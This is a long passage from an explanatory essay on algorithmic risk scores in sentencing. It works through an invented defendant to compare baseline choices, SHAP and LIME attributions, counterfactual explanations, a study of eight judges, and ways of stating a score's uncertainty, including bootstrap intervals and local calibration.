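|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −2.00 | −0.81 |
| Three prior convictions | +0.90 | +0.30 |
| Age 24 | +0.80 | +0.56 |
| Breach of supervision | +0.60 | +0.45 |
| Unemployed | +0.50 | +0.30 |
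| **Sum (log-odds)** | **0.80** | **0.80** |

Both columns are exact, but the criminal record contributes most to the score when measured from zero (left), and age contributes most when measured from the average (right). This is because most defendants in this court also have convictions, but fewer than a third are under 25. A judge who reads the left column may conclude that the score mostly repeats a record the court already knows about, while one who reads the right column may wonder whether to hold someone's youth against them.

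Comparing the defendant only with others under 25 changes the contributions again. Suppose these defendants average one prior conviction, half are unemployed and 20% have a breach. The defendant's convictions then contribute 0.60, the breach 0.48 and unemployment 0.25. Age contributes nothing because everyone in the group is under 25.

The right baseline depends on the question being asked, so no calculation can pick it. An explanation therefore has to state its baseline, for instance by beginning "compared with the average person sentenced in this court". Otherwise, whoever writes the explanation can decide which factor is given as the main reason by changing the baseline.

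American credit law already requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. One method the official commentary accepts, quoted in O'Shaughnessy's *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), takes the average applicant as the baseline and lists the factors on which the rejected applicant scored furthest below it. An equivalent rule for sentencing would list the invented defendant's age first. The commentary also accepts other methods, so two lenders could give the same applicant different reasons without breaking the rule. A sentencing rule could avoid that by fixing one baseline for everyone.

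### LIME and SHAP

In *AI-Assisted Sentencing Modeling Under Explainability Constraints*, Sun and Shen take their local explanations directly from an additive model. An opaque model needs a post hoc method, and the best known are LIME and SHAP.

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of a person's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a small linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies that resemble the real record. The weights in the small formula are the explanation. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) set out in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, the method looks for the formula g that minimises

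Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model, each x′ is one of the altered copies, π(x′) is larger for copies close to the real record, and Ω(g) penalizes g for using many inputs. The person running LIME has to choose what counts as close, and a different choice can change the weights.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, fits the same general form but takes its weighting from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the inputs as the team and the score as the winnings. For a model with n inputs, input j gets

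φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not include j, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The quantity v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the defendant's values and the others take values from a reference group. If the defendant's values are filled in one at a time, the SHAP value for input j is the average change in the output when j is filled in, taken over all possible orders.

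The order matters only when inputs interact. One example is the version of the invented model that deducts 0.30 for people who are both under 25 and unemployed. Measured from zero, age adds 0.80 if it comes first, and unemployment then adds 0.20. If unemployment comes first, it adds 0.50, and age then adds 0.50. SHAP averages these to 0.65 for age and 0.35 for unemployment, which splits the deduction evenly. The even split is a convention, because nothing in the model shows that half of the deduction belongs to age.

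In an additive model, which has no interactions, each fact changes the log-odds by the same amount regardless of the order in which the facts are added. SHAP then returns each input's contribution minus that input's average contribution in the reference group, which is the value in the right-hand column of the table above.

SHAP can still help readers of an additive model who would rather see percentage points than log-odds. The probability is 12% for the person at zero and 69% for the defendant. SHAP divides the 57-point difference by averaging over the 24 orders in which the four inputs can be added, which gives 19 points to the convictions, 16 to age, 12 to the breach and 10 to unemployment. This can be done by hand for four inputs. A model with 137 inputs has about 10⁴¹ sets of inputs to evaluate, so except in special cases such as decision trees, the software uses a sample, which adds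 some error.

### When inputs go together

Suppose that a quarter of the people in the development data were unemployed and had a breach, while everyone else had a job and no breach. No statistician could then work out the separate weights, because the two facts always appear together. These three versions of the model would fit the data equally well:

| Weight for unemployment | Weight for breach | Defendant's log-odds as recorded | Log-odds if the defendant turns out to have a job |
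|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.10 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.30 |

All three versions give the defendant the same score, but an exact breakdown of each shows a different main factor behind it. This difference becomes serious if the employment entry is wrong, because the corrected probability is 0.57, 0.69 or 0.43, depending on which version the developers happened to choose.

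Correlation also makes SHAP ambiguous for a single fixed model. The middle version, for example, gives unemployment no weight. While the breach is hidden, SHAP has to fill it in from the reference group. If it draws from everyone, the breach gets a contribution of about 0.83 and unemployment gets none. If it draws only from people who are unemployed, like the defendant, it always draws someone with a breach, and the two facts get 0.41 each. The second calculation may help someone looking for proxies, but it would mislead a defendant checking the file, because correcting the employment entry would not change this score.

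The dispute over COMPAS and race ran into the same difficulty. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the Broward County data. When Rudin and colleagues tried to predict the part of the general COMPAS score that age did not account for, their best method had a typical error of 0.506 with race among the inputs and 0.520 without it. Two models can therefore predict the score almost equally well even though one depends on race and the other does not.

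Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful to the model, stable when developers retrain it, and free of ties. If two inputs are interchangeable, retraining on the same data with a different random seed reverses their order half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They propose averaging each input's SHAP values across at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the order is unclear, which brings reversals below 1%.

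Their result concerns rankings for a whole model, not the breakdown of one defendant's score. An exact breakdown will stay the same as long as the agency keeps the same model. It could change when a vendor retrains the model, even if the defendant's facts and the training data stay the same. The averaging remedy is also awkward for courts because it describes what 25 models have in common, when only one of them scored the defendant.

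Grouping inputs is a more practical fix. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that attributions to whole groups can succeed. In the table above, unemployment and the breach together contribute 1.10 in every version. An explanation could give that total and add that the data can't support a finer split. A lawyer can rely on this explanation, though it is less satisfying to read than a ranked list.

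### Disagreement and manipulation

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) applied four explanation methods to a single prediction about one person, made by a model trained on census income data. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first of the twelve inputs, while DiCE attributed the most to the ninth. The paper also compared two different models trained on a diabetes dataset. Their predictions matched in 94% of cases, but SHAP explained the two models differently even for a patient who received the same prediction from both. On breast cancer data, SHAP explanations for a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those for a model trained on random labels.

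These illustrations don't show how often methods disagree in practice. One could object that the methods measure different things, so they need not agree. Bordt and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that it was their point. An opaque model has no single true list of reasons to check an explanation against, so nobody can prove one reasonable method right and another wrong.

That matters most when the people giving and receiving the explanation want different things. Bordt and colleagues call such settings adversarial and include bail and sentencing decisions among their examples. Whoever runs the model can choose the method, its settings and the reference group, and can keep whichever explanation is hardest to challenge. An outside examiner can test the explanation only by running the model on new cases, and an examiner who can do that should test the model directly and ignore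 the explanation.

A probation service might answer that it is not the defendant's opponent. It has no obvious interest in hiding an error, and Bordt and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations help people who share a goal find faults in a model. This answer is weaker when a private vendor supplies the explanation, because the vendor has a product to defend. It is weaker still after someone has challenged a sentence, because the service may then have to explain its own mistake.

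#### Hiding race from LIME and SHAP

Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer could hide a classifier's use of race from LIME and SHAP. They took the COMPAS records from Broward County, held back a tenth for testing, and built a classifier that decided by race alone. Without any disguise, LIME and SHAP would rank race as the most important input. The researchers then disguised the classifier and added a made-up input that had nothing to do with race. LIME ranked the made-up input first for every defendant in the test group. SHAP ranked something other than race first for 84% of them, or 67% when the researchers used two made-up inputs.

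The disguise worked better against LIME, where all of the classifier's decisions about real defendants stayed the same, than against SHAP, where 91% did. A disguise built for LIME failed to fool SHAP, so an examiner who runs both methods is more likely to notice it. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this kind of manipulation.

A court could detect this classifier's bias without LIME or SHAP. It rates every Black defendant as high risk and everyone else as low, so a table of ratings by race would reveal the bias in minutes. The bias would be harder to detect from such a table if a developer mixed a smaller racial penalty with legitimate factors. The experiment shows that a clean explanation is no evidence of a fair model, but it doesn't show that anyone has disguised a risk instrument used in court.

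#### Why a contribution may not predict the effect of a change

Even a SHAP explanation that no one has tampered with can mislead someone who wants to know what would happen if a fact were different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every method that, like SHAP, is both *complete* and *linear*. A complete method's contributions add up to the difference between the person's output and the average output of the reference group. A linear method treats each input separately when the model has no interactions.

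In the invented model, defendants have two prior convictions on average. If the average defendant is the baseline, a defendant with two convictions gets a contribution of zero from them. Removing one would still lower the log-odds by 0.30, so the zero could mislead a reader into thinking that the convictions made no difference.

Anyone who can see the formula can avoid this mistake, but with an opaque model, the zero is compatible with almost any relationship between the input and the score. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, whatever contribution SHAP reports, a sufficiently flexible model can have that contribution and still behave in any way near the person's actual values. Someone who sees only the contribution therefore can't be sure of doing better than a coin toss at guessing whether raising an input raises the score. In one family of very simple curved models, guessing from the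 contribution's sign gives the wrong answer at least a quarter of the time.

Real models may behave better than the worst case in a proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether SHAP could predict the direction of a change or identify inputs that had little effect. SHAP did about as well as guessing. LIME and other methods that look only near the person's record could do better on simple tables of data, but none of them did on images.

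The proof doesn't cover linear models such as the invented one, where attributions do identify the weights. For opaque models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend simply changing the input and running the model again instead. An agency that can produce a SHAP explanation can also do that.

Fixing the method, settings and reference group by rule would meet part of Bordt and colleagues' objection, because the agency could no longer choose whichever explanation suited it, but it would not make the explanation true. O'Shaughnessy reports that in 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that reasons for credit decisions based on "approximate models" might not meet the legal standard of accuracy. It would be odd to accept a lower standard for a prison sentence. Bordt and colleagues expect much of their criticism not to apply to models that people can read directly, although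 they knew of no research that had tested such models between opposed parties. In an additive model, the only choice left is the baseline, which the court can see.

### Contributing to the score and causing crime

Even if the file is correct, the formula is public and the baseline is stated, the breach of supervision adds 0.60 to the defendant's log-odds only because the formula adds 0.60 for everyone with a recorded breach. The developers chose that weight because people with a breach were reconvicted more often than people who were similar on the other three inputs.

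That pattern could have several causes. Perhaps people who miss appointments are also drifting back towards crime. Perhaps drug addiction leads to both. Or perhaps some officers record every missed appointment and then watch those people more closely, so more of their offences are detected. The weight would be 0.60 in each case, but the right response would differ. Drug treatment might help in the second case, while in the third the defendant may be no more dangerous than someone with a less strict officer.

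Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, argue that LIME and SHAP pick up correlations between a model's inputs and its output. Their causal method estimates how likely the output would have been to change if a fact had been different, allowing for that fact's effects on other inputs. For one rejected loan applicant, they estimated a 28% chance of approval if the loan's stated purpose had been furniture.

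At sentencing, such a method could account for the possibility that losing a job makes a breach more likely, in which case unemployment affects the score both directly and through the breach. The method requires a diagram of which facts influence which, and the parties may disagree about what it should show. It also explains only what causes the model's output. It can't establish whether a job would keep this defendant from offending, which would take evidence about what happens when similar people find work.

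An officer writing a presentence report can accurately say that the recorded breach raised the score, but would need evidence from outside the model to say that the breach makes the defendant more likely to offend.

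## Finding which changes would move the defendant to another category

A counterfactual explanation, unlike a list of contributions, shows which changes would have moved the invented defendant out of the high category. It gives the set of facts most similar to the recorded ones that would have produced a different result.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining automated decisions by identifying changes that would have led to a different outcome, without disclosing the model. In its example, a bank tells a rejected applicant with an income of £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan.

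### The nearest case with a different result

Let x be the person's inputs, f the model and y′ the result someone wants to reach. The task is to find the inputs x′ that

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

where d measures how different x′ is from x. For models too complex to solve this directly, Wachter and colleagues minimise a single quantity instead:

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises differences from the person's real data. The software finds the x′ with the lowest total penalty, raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. Because a search can get stuck on a poor solution, the software runs it from several random starting points and keeps the best result.

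The invented model is small enough to try every change by hand. The "high" category starts at a probability of 0.60, which equals log-odds of about 0.41. If "medium" runs from 0.30 up to 0.60, a change has to lower the defendant's log-odds of 0.80 by about 0.40 to move them from "high" to "medium".

| Change to the recorded facts | Log-odds | Probability | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.69 | High |
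| One prior conviction fewer | 0.50 | 0.62 | High |
| Employed | 0.30 | 0.57 | Medium |
| No breach of supervision | 0.20 | 0.55 | Medium |
| Two prior convictions fewer | 0.20 | 0.55 | Medium |
| Aged 25 | 0.00 | 0.50 | Medium |

In *AI-Assisted Sentencing Modeling Under Explainability Constraints*, Sun and Shen want every counterfactual to be valid, close to the real case, limited to few changes and, where possible, feasible. "One prior conviction fewer" isn't valid, because the category stays the same. "Employed and no breach" is valid but changes more than necessary. Feasibility is harder to define, because it depends on how the reader wants to use the answer.

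Four single changes in the table are valid, and which is nearest depends on d. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the input's *median absolute deviation*, the median distance between people's values and the median value, and add up the results. This makes a change count for less if the input varies a lot, and it favours answers that change only a few inputs. But it fails for most yes-or-no facts. If 40% of defendants are unemployed, the median defendant has a job and more than half of the distances are zero, so the median distance is zero and the software would have to divide by it.

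Sun and Shen use the Gower distance, which puts every difference on a scale from 0 to 1. If conviction counts in the data range from 0 to 10, removing two convictions is a distance of 0.2, while getting a job is a distance of 1. Having two fewer prior convictions is then the nearest counterfactual because of the range of counts in the data, rather than anything about this defendant.

Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. With a simple distance, the counterfactuals included fractional and negative values for race, and one raised a student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. The counterfactuals made sense after the researchers restricted race to its two real values and rescaled the distance. For both Black students among the five examples,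 the counterfactual changed their race to white, which showed that the model was using race. The counterfactuals for the three white students didn't mention race, although the same model had scored them, so a counterfactual that leaves race out is no evidence that race didn't matter.

### Testing, contesting and advising

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) distinguishes *contrastive explanations*, which explain why a bank rejected a loan applicant, from *consequential recommendations*, which explain how the applicant could get the loan next time. At sentencing, counterfactuals have three uses that should be kept separate, and each permits different changes.

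| Use | Question | Changes to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model's sensitivity | How easily would the category change? | Any small change to any input, up or down |
| Contesting a record | Which disputed entry would change the category? | Any correction of a disputed entry, including removing a conviction |
| Advising the defendant | What could lower the score next time? | Only what this person can still do |

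Having a job, having no breach or being a year older would each have been enough to move the defendant out of the high category. Someone with six prior convictions and otherwise the same facts has a probability of 0.85 and would stay in the high category after any one of those changes. This difference matters most when nobody has verified the relevant entry for employment, breach or age.

A defence lawyer with a week before sentencing may have to choose which record to try to correct first. Suppose one conviction was counted twice and no formal finding supports the breach. Correcting the conviction count leaves the score at 0.62, which is still in the high category. Removing the breach moves the defendant to medium, so the lawyer should start with the supervision file. The lawyer should still get the conviction corrected, because the judge reads the criminal record as well as the score.

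Wachter and colleagues had error-checking in mind when they treated inputs as independent of each other. A clerk's mistake in one entry doesn't normally cause a mistake in another, so changing one entry and holding the rest constant is a sensible way to look for errors. The European Court of Justice mentioned information about how changing an entry would change the result in a 2025 ruling on credit scoring.

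Sun and Shen forbid counterfactuals that reduce a person's criminal history, and they list age, sex and race as unchangeable. Their software generates five counterfactuals and shows the one with the fewest changes. If a breach of supervision counts as criminal history, the only single change it could show the invented defendant is that having a job would have made the category medium. The defendant would not learn that removing the breach would do the same, even though the evidence for the breach is thin. If a clerk had copied two of someone else's convictions into the file, the defendant could not learn from the explanation that those two entries decided the category.

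The ban makes sense for advice, because nobody can undo a conviction. It also stops an explanation from seeming to treat proven offences as optional. But Sun and Shen say that counterfactuals are meant to show the model's sensitivity, not to prescribe a plan of action. For that purpose, the ban removes some of the most informative changes. A separate search for each use, with its own list of permitted changes, would solve the problem and add little computing time, since their software takes only 2.3 seconds per person.

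Their rules on age are also inconsistent. One holds age fixed, while another allows it to differ by up to five years. Only the second would let the defendant learn that the score will drop on their 25th birthday.

### Advice that may not work

With some instruments, there are no changes to recommend to a defendant. Galhotra and colleagues applied their causal method to COMPAS data but did not compute recommended actions, because the inputs described past crimes. They did find that having fewer prior crimes would help white defendants' scores more than Black defendants', so the same correction to a record may help one person more than another.

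Where advice is possible, it depends on assumptions that are easy to miss. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identified four:

- Changing an input corresponds to a clear action in the real world.
- The data alone can show how large a change in one input is compared with a change in another.
- The advice has no effect on other parts of the person's life.
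- The model stays the same, moving an input in the recommended direction always helps, and there are only two possible outcomes.

The invented defendant shows how the first one fails. According to the table, finding a job would move the defendant to medium if everything else stayed the same. But by the next assessment, the present conviction will count as a fourth prior. With a job, the defendant's log-odds will then be 0.60 and the probability 0.65, which is still high. If the defendant instead stays unemployed and turns 25, the probability will be 0.57, which is medium.

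As for the second assumption, Barocas and colleagues would prefer to measure a change by the money, effort or time it would take the person. But these amounts differ between people, and an agency can estimate them only by asking about health, family and plans. To give advice that respects the defendant's choices, the agency would have to intrude on the defendant's privacy.

The third assumption fails if, for example, the only available job has night shifts that clash with a drug treatment course. The invented model has no input for treatment, so the defendant's risk score would fall if they dropped out of the course to take the job.

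The agency may also replace the formula before the defendant's next assessment. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a company could promise the better result to anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. A probation service could promise to rescore the defendant with the old formula, but it could not promise how a judge would use the result. Sun and Shen partly address the worry about direction by requiring their model's predicted risk to fall with age and rise with convictions. They describe no such constraint for months at the current address, so a longer stay could in principle raise the score. There are also more than two sentencing categories, and the changes needed depend on which one the defendant is trying to reach. A job is enough to reach medium, but reaching low would also take no breach and two fewer convictions.

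#### Changes that poverty puts out of reach

Employment is changeable in principle, but a defendant may lack transport or a stable address, or have a disability that local employers won't accommodate. Sun and Shen recognise this and would attach a notice to each counterfactual, stating that some changes need support from institutions and that failing to make them doesn't show greater culpability.

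The notice may discourage a judge from blaming the defendant, but unemployment still adds 0.50 to the score. Standard fairness checks are also likely to miss the problem. One common check compares the average distance two groups must move to get a better result. On the Gower scale, getting a job counts as a distance of 1 for everyone, so two groups could score as equal even if one of them lives where nobody is hiring.

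A counterfactual that lists only changeable facts can also mislead people about why the score was high. The defendant's age added more to the score than unemployment or the breach, but someone who reads only "a job would have made the category medium" may conclude that the rating was within the defendant's control. Barocas and colleagues warn of this, and note that a list of the main factors that counted against the person, which American credit law requires, may be better for justifying a decision.

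### Choosing and manipulating the answer

Several counterfactuals can be true at once, so whoever writes the explanation can choose which to report. For the same defendant, a probation service might accurately report that having a job would have changed the category, and a defence lawyer might accurately report that the category would have been different without the disputed breach.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient reasons from necessary ones and finds that nearly all existing methods produce one kind of sufficient reason. Having a job would be sufficient to move the invented defendant out of the high category, but it isn't necessary, because removing the breach would also move him out. A reader who sees only one of these changes could easily assume that no other change would work.

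The obvious remedy is to list every valid change that includes nothing unnecessary. The invented defendant has four, which fit in a short table. Barocas and colleagues expect companies to object that enough counterfactuals reveal the model. This is true of a simple formula. If a report shows that having a job would lower the probability from 0.69 to 0.57, anyone can work out that unemployment has a weight of about 0.50, and four such results would reveal all four weights. This doesn't matter if the formula is already public. A vendor with a secret formula could report only the categories, which reveal much less.

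#### A model that hides cheaper changes

Dishonest developers can also train a model so that its counterfactual explanations hide unequal treatment. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) describes models that appeared to offer two groups equally easy routes to a better result. After a small, secret adjustment to the favoured group's inputs, the software found much easier routes for its members. In one loan example, the adjustment changed a man's age by half a year.

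The trick exploits the way the software searches. Many methods improve an answer in small steps and stop when no small step improves it further, so where they stop can depend on where they start. The model was designed so that ordinary starting points led to distant solutions and adjusted ones led to near solutions. On data about loans and about violent crime in communities, the solutions found from the adjusted inputs were 2 to 20 times closer, and the models were no less accurate.

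Slack and colleagues found that explanations were harder to manipulate when the starting point included random noise, the search used fewer inputs or the model was simpler. If an instrument has only a few inputs, a computer can check every combination, which avoids the weakness entirely. Sun and Shen instead chose DiCE, one of the methods that Slack and colleagues manipulated, and describe using it with a search that follows the model's slope. That is an odd choice for their model, whose curves consist of small flat steps. Nobody has reported this kind of manipulation in a court, but checking every combination would be safer and easier to explain.

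### What eight judges did with counterfactuals

Sun and Shen expect counterfactuals to help judges decide how far to trust a score. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) tested a similar idea with eight sitting state judges, four from a state in the Mountain region of the US and four from one in the Southwest. The judges had served 16.4 years on average, and all worked in districts that used the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool with nine factors. The tool scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and a local table turns the two scores into a recommendation.

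The researchers built realistic cases from 500 anonymised records from an Iowa county. They used the records of men charged with non-violent crimes and invented names and other personal details. Each judge read a case and the tool's recommendation, thought aloud and chose one of six increasingly restrictive release options. The judge then saw a list of changes to the defendant's record, each of which would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient on its own, and could revise the decision. The sessions took about an hour on Zoom, and judges completed an average of 4.4 cases each, or about 35 in total.

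At first the judges almost always mistook the hypothetical changes for real updates to the defendant's record, and changed their decisions to match. Some asked what the new pending charge was for. Others were stuck because the list contained changes in both directions, which could not all be true of the same person. This happened even though the first four judges had received a short tutorial and answered comprehension questions.

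For the other four, the researchers added a live presentation that explained counterfactuals and suggested concrete ways to use them. Nearly all of these judges could then explain the idea, but they still made the same mistake on the cases. Once the researchers corrected them, judges in both rounds generally ignored the counterfactuals and returned to their original decisions. One judge asked the question that became the paper's title, and another was "even more firmly convinced" of having been right.

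One judge did see a use for counterfactuals. If a single change moved the recommendation several steps, say from a monthly phone call to home detention, this judge would ask why the tool was so sensitive, as the researchers had hoped. But the judge also worried that the original recommendation might not be restrictive enough, so evidence that a small change could alter the score could lead to harsher treatment. The judge could also imagine using a counterfactual in court to decide which factor to ask about, such as a missed hearing from before the defendant completed treatment.

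Yacoby and colleagues think legal training explains the pattern. Lawyers learn to ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but not how a model would have scored a defendant with a different past. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of people without legal training, so it can't show that judges find counterfactuals more confusing than other people would.

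The study has other limitations. Eight volunteers, some recruited through other participants, can't represent all judges. The researchers tested only one layout, the decisions had no consequences, and people often describe their own reasoning inaccurately. The judges were also used to working with the tool without explanations. Still, all eight misread the counterfactuals, and better training didn't prevent it, which is strong evidence against simply adding such a list to a presentence report. The mistake is dangerous because a judge could imprison someone based on a hypothetical conviction.

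None of the records in the study was in dispute, so it didn't test the use that matters most to a defendant, which is showing how the category would change if a disputed fact were wrong. One judge said the changes might matter if they were in fact true, and a defence lawyer who contests a recorded breach is making that kind of claim. The report could therefore read: "The file records a breach, which the defendant disputes. If the court finds that there was none, the category is medium." The judge would then settle a question of fact, which is ordinary judicial work, knowing how the finding affects the category. This seems more promising than a list of hypotheticals, but it would need testing.

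### Newer attempts to make counterfactuals useful

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) cites a finding that only 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual method evaluate it with users. In its own online study, people estimated house prices with help from a model, and the paper reports benefits from counterfactuals that give a range instead of a single value. For the invented defendant, a range would be "medium with no more than one prior conviction, high with two or more". This is easier to check against a court record than "two fewer", and it shows that correcting a single conviction isn't enough to reach medium.

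Another approach is to let people say which changes are possible for them. According to *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), earlier research found that people benefited more from setting limits, such as ruling out a change or giving a feasible range, than from ranking the inputs by priority. A defendant who can't work because of a disability could rule out employment. The explanation would then have to show that the defendant's only option is to wait until they turn 25. The defence should be able to run the search itself, so that the defendant doesn't have to disclose a medical condition to the prosecution to get that answer.

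Chatbots can turn a counterfactual into practical steps, but in *Show Me How* (2025), novices who used a chatbot with counterfactuals knew little about the errors such systems make and seemed inclined to rely on it too much. Better-informed users were more cautious. The study didn't measure over-reliance directly. A defendant in custody, who can't easily check an answer, would probably be closer to the novices. A chatbot that invents a training programme or a rule about reassessment could do more harm than a plain table.

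None of these studies involved judges or actual sentencing decisions. The judge who saw a use for large jumps suggested a design that researchers could try next, in which the court asks about one fact instead of receiving a list. If the formula is public and additive, a court could already work out the answer with a calculator.

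## Stating how uncertain the score is

Several things can make the invented defendant's probability of 0.69 a poor guide to what this person will do, even though it looks exact. An uncertainty statement has to treat them separately because they have different remedies. For instance, a larger sample reduces sampling error, while a call to an employer settles a doubtful entry about the defendant's job.

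| Source of uncertainty | Method | Result for the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome itself | The probability, or a conformal set | 31 of 100 such people get no new conviction |
| Limited data | Bootstrap | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| Doubtful entries | Rescoring, or multiple imputation | 0.57 with a job, 0.69 without |
| Choice of model | Scoring the file with similarly accurate models | High with one, medium with another |
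| A different population | Local calibration table | About 0.55 in this county |

Better statistics cannot remove the uncertainty about the outcome. Even if 0.69 is exactly right, 31 of 100 people with these recorded facts get no new conviction within two years, and they get the same score as the other 69. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, compare this to a coin flip, where the chance of tails is known to be 50% but nobody can predict the next result. Such a probability can still matter. They note that we would at least consider acting if someone had a 50% chance of attempting murder within a week.

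### Limited data

The developers estimated the model's weights from a sample of people, and another sample would have given slightly different weights. The *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. Suppose it is 0.25 for the defendant's log-odds. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, and intervals calculated this way contain the true value in 95% of samples. Here the interval runs from 0.31 to 1.29 in log-odds, or from 0.58 to 0.78 in probability, which includes the 0.60 threshold for "high".

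The bootstrap produces such an interval by imitating the drawing of new samples:

1. Draw people at random from the development data until the new sample is as large as the original. Return each person after the draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Fit the model to this sample and score the defendant with it.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Sort the 1,000 probabilities and discard the lowest 25 and the highest 25. The rest span the 95% interval.

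With a standard error of 0.25, about 94% of the refitted models would still rate the defendant high. A judge may find that figure more useful than the interval, which doesn't show how often the category would change. Four times as much data would roughly halve the standard error and narrow the interval to between 0.64 and 0.74, entirely within the high category, but it would not change the figure of 31 people in 100.

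In *AI-Assisted Sentencing Modeling Under Explainability Constraints*, Sun and Shen refit their model 100 times and give the example of a hypothetical defendant with a predicted probability of 0.62. The refitted predictions have a standard deviation of 0.04, which gives an interval of 0.54 to 0.70. They call this relatively narrow and conclude that the model has enough data on similar people. But their higher category starts at 0.55, and their sample report doesn't mention that the interval crosses this boundary. They also calculate the interval by adding and subtracting a margin directly from the probability, which can give limits below 0 or above 1. A prediction of 0.97 with the same standard deviation would have an upper limit of 1.05.

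A bootstrap can't detect errors that run through all the data. If police watched some of these people more closely than others, every refitted model would reflect that difference.

### Doubtful entries

Nobody has verified that the defendant is unemployed. The simplest response is to score the file both ways, which gives 0.69 without a job and 0.57 with one. If the breach of supervision is also in dispute, the possible scores range from 0.43 to 0.69.

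*Multiple imputation* fills in a missing entry several times with plausible values. A statistician fits a model that predicts the entry from the rest of the file, and uses it to draw values for, say, 50 completed copies. The risk model scores each copy, and the report gives the average and spread of the scores. If 60% of people with a similar file are unemployed, about 30 copies would list the defendant as unemployed and 20 as employed, and the average predicted probability would be 0.64.

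That average is a poor score to give a judge. The defendant either has a job or doesn't, so 0.64 is wrong either way, and it falls in the high category even though one of the two possible scores is medium. It also depends on how many other people are out of work. Imputation makes more sense when developers are fitting a model to thousands of files with gaps and can't contact every employer.

Sun and Shen use the method more sensibly in their example. Their invented defendant scores 0.58 with a job and 0.69 without one, and the sample report recommends verifying employment before anyone settles the risk category. Verifying employment would not remove the sampling error. If the defendant has a job and the standard error stays at 0.25, the interval is still 0.45 to 0.69.

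Imrey and Dawid point out that an instrument's tested accuracy already reflects ordinary recording errors, because the developers' own files contained them. That is a good reason not to lower the accuracy estimate again for such errors, but it doesn't answer a defendant whose own record contains one.

### Similarly accurate models that disagree

Suppose a second team used the same records, left out employment and arrived at this formula:

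log-odds = −1.8 + 0.35 per prior conviction + 0.50 if under 25 + 0.60 if the person once breached supervision

The defendant's log-odds are now 0.35 and the probability is 0.59, just inside the medium category. For a 40-year-old with seven convictions, a job and no breach, the probability rises instead, from 0.52 under the original formula to 0.66 under this one.

Such differences can cancel out in the accuracy figures. Suppose two models each make a correct yes-or-no prediction for 700 of 1,000 people. If they disagree about 80 people, each model must be correct for 40 of them. They could disagree about up to 600 people and still be equally accurate. For everyone they disagree about, the prediction depends on which model the agency happened to choose.

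The two diabetes models that Bordt and colleagues compared gave conflicting predictions for 6% of patients. Berk and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*, describe how easily this could happen to a defendant. A model that puts the chance of a violent arrest at 0.51 has to predict an arrest, but another random split of the same data into training and test sets could easily reverse that prediction. They offer this as an illustration and do not count how many people it would affect.

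A bootstrap would miss much of this disagreement, because every refitted model has the same inputs and the same general form. A better check is to score the defendant with several different models. Sun and Shen trained five comparison models on the same Broward County records, so they could report, for example, that four of six models rate a person as high risk. The agency would need to decide in advance which models count as similarly accurate. Otherwise, either side could add weak models until it got the result it wanted.

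### A different population

An instrument can have small sampling errors and still be badly wrong in a new place. OxRec overestimated reoffending in the Netherlands until its developers adjusted it. A court can look for this problem with a calibration table, which compares predictions with what happened to people sentenced locally. The counts here are invented:

| Predicted probability | People | Average prediction | New convictions | 95% interval |
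|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | 200 | 18% | 34 (17%) | 12–23% |
| 0.30 to 0.59 | 150 | 44% | 60 (40%) | 33–48% |
| 0.60 and above | 100 | 69% | 55 (55%) | 45–64% |

The first two rows are compatible with good calibration. In the last row, the average prediction is above the whole interval, so the instrument probably overestimates risk for people it rates as high risk. A judge in this county should read the defendant's 0.69 as about 0.55, which would be medium risk.

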